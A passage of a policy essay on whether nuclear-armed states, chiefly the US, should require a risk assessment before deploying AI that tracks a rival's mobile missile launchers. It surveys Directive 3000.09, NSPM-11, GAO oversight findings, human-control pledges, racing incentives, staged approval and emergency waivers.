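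The directive's scope may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover reconnaissance software that guides strikes, though perhaps not software that only warns leaders. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead. Clearer definitions would help officials apply the directive consistently, but it would still not cover a launcher tracker as long as the definitions depend on who or what selects a target.

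### From caution to speed

For about 20 months the United States had a broader rule. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25. An accompanying framework required agencies to assess the expected benefits and the risks of "high-impact" uses of AI in national security. These included AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security, which could have covered a launcher tracker. The framework did not specifically require agencies to consider an adversary's deterrent, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive its safeguards.

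The framework also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a warning to the reader. It was probably still in force when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in spring 2026. That report may not have counted as based solely on AI output, since the analyst had fed classified intelligence into the chatbot. Even so, the episode suggests that a rule has little effect if analysts don't know it or nobody checks that they follow it.

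The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The new memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and for testing to show it. It left most of the details to later documents:

- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days;
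- a classified annex, also due within 90 days;
- standard methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days.

The first of these should follow the government's civilian AI guidance where appropriate. That guidance requires testing and an impact assessment before agencies use high-impact AI, so the new policy could restore part of what the framework required. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear forces. The annex might mention them, but a rival government that can't read it has no reason to be reassured.

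Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil liberties group, is harsher, accusing the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC focuses more on Americans' rights than on nuclear stability, and few critics concerned with either have asked how Moscow or Beijing would interpret faster adoption.

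The shift had begun in January, when the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a strategy for "Military AI Dominance". Under the strategy, suppliers should be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board to eliminate "blockers", which include testing and certification. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that such barriers are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

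Hegseth has a point, since delays in testing a useful tool can lead to deaths in a war. But the board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. If the Pentagon set a precondition for AI reconnaissance by policy, the board could waive it at its next monthly meeting. Only Congress could set a precondition that sponsors could not remove this way.

Congress has said little on the subject. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Neither act requires anyone to analyse how a reconnaissance tool would affect a rival's nuclear forces.

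| US rule | Analysis before deployment? | Must officials consider an adversary's deterrent? | Who can waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Testing for weapons and senior review for some, but nothing for unarmed reconnaissance | No | The deputy secretary, in cases of urgent military need |
| October 2024 framework, now rescinded | Assessment of benefits and risks for high-impact uses | Not specifically | An agency's chief AI officer |
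| January 2026 strategy | Treats testing as a possible blocker | No | The Barrier Removal Board, for anything not in a statute |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Testing, by methods set later | Not in the public text | The public text names nobody |
| Authorization act for 2025 | No | No | Only Congress can change it |

### Who checks?

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. One is Project Maven, which now directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees "Responsible AI", a programme meant to make such tools safe and trustworthy enough for the armed forces to adopt quickly.

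The division responsible for the programme had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

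GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases the respondents knew of no requirements that matched the programme's principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten selected cases can't establish a rate for all 378, but they suggest that a new requirement might not automatically reach the people running the software.

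The reporting lines have changed too. Until August 2025 the chief AI officer reported to the deputy secretary. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who therefore supervises both the people who check AI and the team that removes barriers, including checks.

GAO recommended more staff for the division and clearer duties for the council. Both would help, but neither would create the common standard for verifying AI output that the military lacked in the ship case. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since adopted one.

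### Other nuclear-armed states

Comparison with other countries is difficult because, as Su and colleagues note, national positions on AI and nuclear weapons remain unclear. Any of these countries may also have secret rules.

Britain's published rules come closest to making risk assessment a general precondition for deployment. Its 2024 policy on "dependable AI" applies to software as well as weapons. It requires project teams to assess risks throughout a system's life and to refer the most serious ones to senior officials or ministers. A British AI system for tracking missile launchers would therefore need a risk assessment. But the policy mainly concerns whether a system is lawful, ethical and safe to use, so an assessment could comply without examining how Russia would react.

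India's defence ministry published a framework in 2024 for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy. It covers software properties such as reliability, security and transparency, so an accurate, secure program for finding Pakistani launchers would score well. Pakistan has called for international rules on military AI but does not appear to have published a comparable framework.

China has come closest to naming the harm that matters here, which is damage to strategic stability. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned of this damage and urged states not to seek absolute military advantage. But this was advice to other governments, above all the United States, and it set no test that a Chinese reconnaissance system must pass. France and Russia have not published a precondition for using AI in reconnaissance either, though France has joined Britain and the United States in a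 promise about human control.

### What promises of human control leave out

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States made a shorter joint commitment in 2024. These promises address the real danger that a machine might launch a nuclear weapon or leave its operators no chance to stop it.

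Even the broadest of these promises allows software that tracks missile launchers. Suppose the software reports that eight of a brigade's twelve launchers have left base. An analyst reads the report, an officer passes it on and a president decides what to do. A human has been involved at every step, but the country that owns the missiles is just as worried that they are exposed.

"Informing" could cover reconnaissance, since a report about launchers could inform a nuclear decision, but Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which specific actions must stay under human oversight. Some states may want a person to approve each step, while others may accept a person who can intervene. Either version would govern how a state uses intelligence about a rival without limiting what it may collect. A promise about using nuclear weapons also doesn't apply to a conventional missile attack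 on the launchers.

International meetings have mostly repeated the same promise. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are voluntary conferences of governments, companies and researchers. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a document that asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use and encouraged risk assessment for military AI in general. China did not endorse it. At the 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

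In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The resolution does not bind states, and it would cover AI that tracks missile launchers only in countries that count reconnaissance as part of NC3.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and pursue disarmament, but it does not regulate reconnaissance. Its members held a review conference in New York in spring 2026. The conference was a poor place to settle the problem in South Asia because its decisions could not have bound India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty.

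Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could instead identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, including for deterrence. The United States and China might, for example, list continuous tracking of mobile launchers but leave out counting them at their bases. National assessors could then test a tool against the list. But the list would also reveal what each state feared most, which is probably why governments find it easier to promise human control.

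### Will rivals wait?

Opponents of a strict precondition argue that a state that binds itself will fall behind. NSPM-11 accuses US competitors of deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, a US rule would delay American tools but not Chinese or Russian ones.

The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. If two states are building software to defend their networks against each other, a year's delay can leave the slower one exposed. States do not compete in this way over launcher trackers. If Red can find Blue's missiles, finding Red's missiles does not make Blue safer unless Blue plans to destroy them first. Blue would do better to hide its own missiles, and a precondition on reconnaissance would not delay that.

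A state that rushes deployment can also harm itself. If Blue's new tracker leads Red to adopt launch on warning, a false alarm in Red's radars could trigger a strike that kills Blue's citizens. Whether a stricter rule can survive competition depends on how large this harm is compared with the advantage of deploying early.

Suppose hurrying saves Blue 300 expected lives a year, and Blue loses 500 because Red hurries. The table compares two cases, in which Blue loses either 100 or 400 lives a year because Red reacts to Blue's hurrying. All the figures are invented.

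| | Blue's haste costs it 100 | Blue's haste costs it 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Blue hurries, Red waits | 200 gained | 100 lost |
| Blue waits, Red hurries | 500 lost | 500 lost |
| Both hurry | 300 lost | 600 lost |

In the first case, Blue does better by hurrying, whether or not Red hurries. If Red faces the same figures, both hurry and are worse off than if both had waited. A precondition would then need an agreement that each side could verify, which is very hard to do with software. In the second case, Blue does better by waiting even if Red hurries, so it should adopt the precondition without asking anything of Red.

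Blue can't tell which case it is in until it has studied how Red would react. A government that skips the analysis because its rivals won't wait has assumed what the analysis was meant to find out. The analysis might confirm that hurrying is the better choice, and an honest supporter of requiring it before deployment has to accept that.

Rivals also watch what the leading state does. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), published 19 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, describes the memorandum as an instruction to the US military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One article from a Shanghai university does not show how the Chinese government will respond, but Chinese officials can cite the memorandum as a reason to hurry, just as US officials may cite China's haste.

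### Delay

A slow review can leave armed forces with worse tools. If the current software falsely reports a missile brigade's departure four times a year, and a new version would do so once, then a year-long assessment of the new version would lead to three extra false reports, any of which might arrive during a crisis.

Staged approval would prevent most of those extra false reports. Assessors could approve the new version for counting launchers at their bases after three months, which would leave less than one extra false report. They could then spend the rest of the year on the feature that follows launchers along roads. The early stages should use conventional targets or archived images wherever possible, because Red can't distinguish a trial that tracks its launchers live from a deployment.

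The Pentagon could not fully assess all 378 of its reported uses of AI, and most of them don't need a full assessment. If one in 20 could observe nuclear forces or send reports to people who plan strikes on them, about 19 would need one. The other 359 would need only a short form recording what the software could observe and who received the results. Even 19 full assessments would be too many for the three people who staffed the Responsible AI division in February 2026, so a government that passed such a rule without hiring assessors would create the backlog that the rule's opponents predict.

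Sorting by risk gives sponsors an incentive to describe a risky tool as a safe one. Inspectors from outside the project should therefore check a random sample of the short forms, with access to the software. If they checked one form in ten, a sponsor who hid one dangerous tool would have a 90% chance of escaping notice, so the penalty would need to be severe, such as losing the project's funding.

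Testing does not always slow adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators a system's strengths and limits. He is right about error rates, since a commander has good reason to ignore an untested tool. His argument does not extend to a rival's fears, because the tracker could work very well for a commander who ignored them.

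### Secrecy and fast-changing software

A precondition for deploying secret software could still be enforced, because reviewers with security clearances could review it even though the public can't.

Secrecy weakens one benefit of the rule, because Red gains no reassurance from an analysis it never hears about or does not believe. The rule would mainly protect Blue from its own mistakes, by giving its leaders a chance to reject or limit a provocative tool. Advocates sometimes hope for more, but Blue can get this benefit without Red's trust.

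The speed of software is a harder problem. The January strategy's 30-day target leaves enough time for a short set of tests but not for war games in which specialists play the adversary.

Directive 3000.09 already offers a way to avoid this problem. It requires a new senior review when changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially beyond what officials approved. A rule for reconnaissance could work the same way. Officials would approve a use, such as counting launchers at five named bases, and any new model that passed the short tests could be used for it. Following launchers on the road would be a new mission and need a new review, even if the model had not changed.

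The rule's effect would depend largely on who decides what counts as "substantially" different. A sponsor who wants to avoid a review will call most changes minor. The rule could instead name a few changes that always require a review, such as a new class of target.

### Emergency waivers

Any workable rule needs an exception for emergencies. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but sets no end date for the waiver. NSPM-11 puts stricter limits on exceptions to a different rule, which directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Each exception can last at most one year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

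Waivers for AI reconnaissance could copy those limits but expire sooner. An official responsible for nuclear policy might approve a 30-day waiver and report it to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence and the armed forces. When it expired, operators would have to return to the previous version of the software. Twelve renewals would extend a 30-day waiver to about a year, so Congress could cut off funding after the second renewal.

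A waiver would be most tempting in a crisis, which is also when a new tracker would frighten Red most. The exception should therefore cover programs that help analysts check a reported launch, but not those that track Red's launchers.
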